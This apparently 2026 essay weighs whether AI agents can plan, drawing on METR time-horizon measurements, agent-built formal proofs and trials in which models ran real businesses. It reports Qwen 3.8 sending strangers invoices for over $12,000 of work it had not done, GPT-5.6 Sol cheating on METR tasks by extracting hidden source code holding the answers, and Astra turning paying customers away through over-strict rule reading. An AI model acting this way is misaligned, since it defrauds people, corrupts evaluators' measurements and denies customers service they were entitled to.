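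Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. They found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

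The interval is so wide mainly because METR has few long tasks. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. None takes over 30 hours, according to a March note by METR (2026). Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Current models have very likely passed 16 hours, so nobody can reliably measure them on this scale.

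In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the time horizon's doubling time at four months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was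 therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which if anything makes the recent progress more impressive.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The comparison is between different tasks, and METR warns that its tasks suit someone new to a project, not an employee who knows it well. Still, slightly untidier work would not explain a 33-fold gap.

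### Proofs that took days instead of years

Two projects from autumn 2026 would be far beyond the top of METR's scale. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project on the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages, and dozens of agents directed by the company's staff converted it into a computer-checked proof in 24 days.

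People chose both theorems, and mathematicians had already proved them, so the agents had published arguments to follow when they wrote the formal proofs. This was more than translation, at least in Axiom's case, because the work exposed errors in those arguments, most of them minor. It is less clear who planned the work from day to day, because "directed" could mean that staff occasionally settled a question or that they decided every morning what each agent should do.

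It also isn't obvious that these count as long tasks. METR doesn't treat a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since many agents can work on them at once. A formal proof falls in between. Once someone has stated the intermediate results, agents can prove many of them separately, but choosing statements that fit together takes planning. The proof checker catches almost every faulty step before anything else depends on it, which keeps errors from accumulating.

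### Fifteen businesses, no profit

Running a business is a planning task with no equivalent of a proof checker. On November 30, 2026, the research company Andon Labs let three models start five real businesses each and run them for 77 hours. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business got $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The models had to come up with their own ideas and find customers without sending unsolicited messages. They also had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

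| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models. Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Andon Labs attributed Astra's inaction more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

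Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists results for each of Fable's businesses. One, a service that printed funeral programmes the same day, brought in $338 from two sales, almost half of Fable's revenue, but lost $503, more than any of the other 14 businesses in the benchmark. Fable could find something people would pay for but spent too much to reach them. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, compared with roughly 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640, and its five businesses together would have lost about $70, ignoring the cost of filling the extra orders.

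So the models may be closer to breaking even than "all lost money" suggests. Seventy-seven hours is also a very short time to judge a business. Andon Labs had no human founders working under the same rules for comparison, and many human founders would probably have lost money too.

Earlier trials went worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none made any. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 of work it hadn't done, which the company cancelled at once. Most of the agents were idle most of the time. In July the same company had given GPT-5.6 Sol a working phone app and told it to grow the business. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that after 24 hours and 1,129 tool calls, the app had gone from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue. The agent made sensible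 changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

In a longer trial, Andon Labs put an agent running Google's Gemini in charge of a Stockholm café in April with a budget of $21,000, while people made and served the food. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month the agent had spent over $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. It arranged permits, electricity and hiring competently, but it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes forgot to order bread. Andon Labs suspects that old orders had dropped out of its context window. If so, these apparent planning mistakes were failures of memory, and better notes might prevent them.

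Models do better at running simulated businesses than real ones. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. Simulated customers follow rules that a model can learn by trying different prices, but real customers may never visit the website.

Models also struggle with work other than making money. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, though they rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

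### Is it planning, or trial and error with a checker?

The pattern so far suggests that models may try things quickly and keep whatever passes a test, without planning much. Even if only one plan in five works, 20 tries will almost always include a good one, and the test can pick it out.

Trial and error can't be the whole explanation, because there are too many bad plans. Three possible actions at each of 20 steps give about 3.5 billion sequences. An agent that finds a good one in two attempts has avoided nearly all the bad ones without the checker's help, so the number of attempts helps show whether an agent is planning. Hundreds of attempts wouldn't look like planning, but the o3 agent's 1.1 attempts on basic Blocksworld problems do.

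The distinction between planning and trial and error is also less sharp than it sounds. LeCun's own planner tries hundreds of movements in a world model. Planning could be described as trial and error done in prediction, where errors have no real consequences. By that definition, Astra planned its 38-move route through the ice maze, even though it used a program to search for it.

Whether the difference matters depends on the consequences of a real error. A rejected line of a formal proof wastes a few tokens. A bad advert wastes money and provides little information, since at Fable's rate a business needs about 59 clicks for one sale, and finding out which of two adverts works better takes many more. A fake invoice can't be recalled once it has been sent to a stranger. In cases like the last two, an agent has to get most of its plan right before acting, and the evidence that models can plan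 is weakest there.

A model can also find a sequence of actions that passes a checker without doing the task as intended. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

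### Status for puzzles, projects and open settings

The ability to plan in puzzles with stated rules no longer counts as missing, though models may have trained on similar problems. Gemini 3 Flash passes the disguised tests without outside planning software, so its ability comes from its weights and the reasoning it writes out. Models still need help with very long solutions, either from a program that generates the moves or from a vote on each move.

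Teams of agents can now do long projects that would take people years, when a program can check every step. This is an ability of the whole system, which includes the checker and human direction as well as the models. Nobody has published results from such a project run without the checker, but it would probably fail, because one false intermediate result could spoil everything built on it.

Deep learning has not produced agents that can plan in open settings. Agents carry out individual steps well, and the December trial suggests that they are getting closer to a profit, but they are poor at predicting what people will do and at deciding when to stop spending. A fairer trial would give 20 agents and 20 human founders the same $1,000 and the same rules for six months, and record how much each spent on ideas that failed. If the agents made a profit as often as the founders, it would no longer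 matter much whether they had planned. But if they first wasted several times as much money as the founders, they would still be relying on trial and error.
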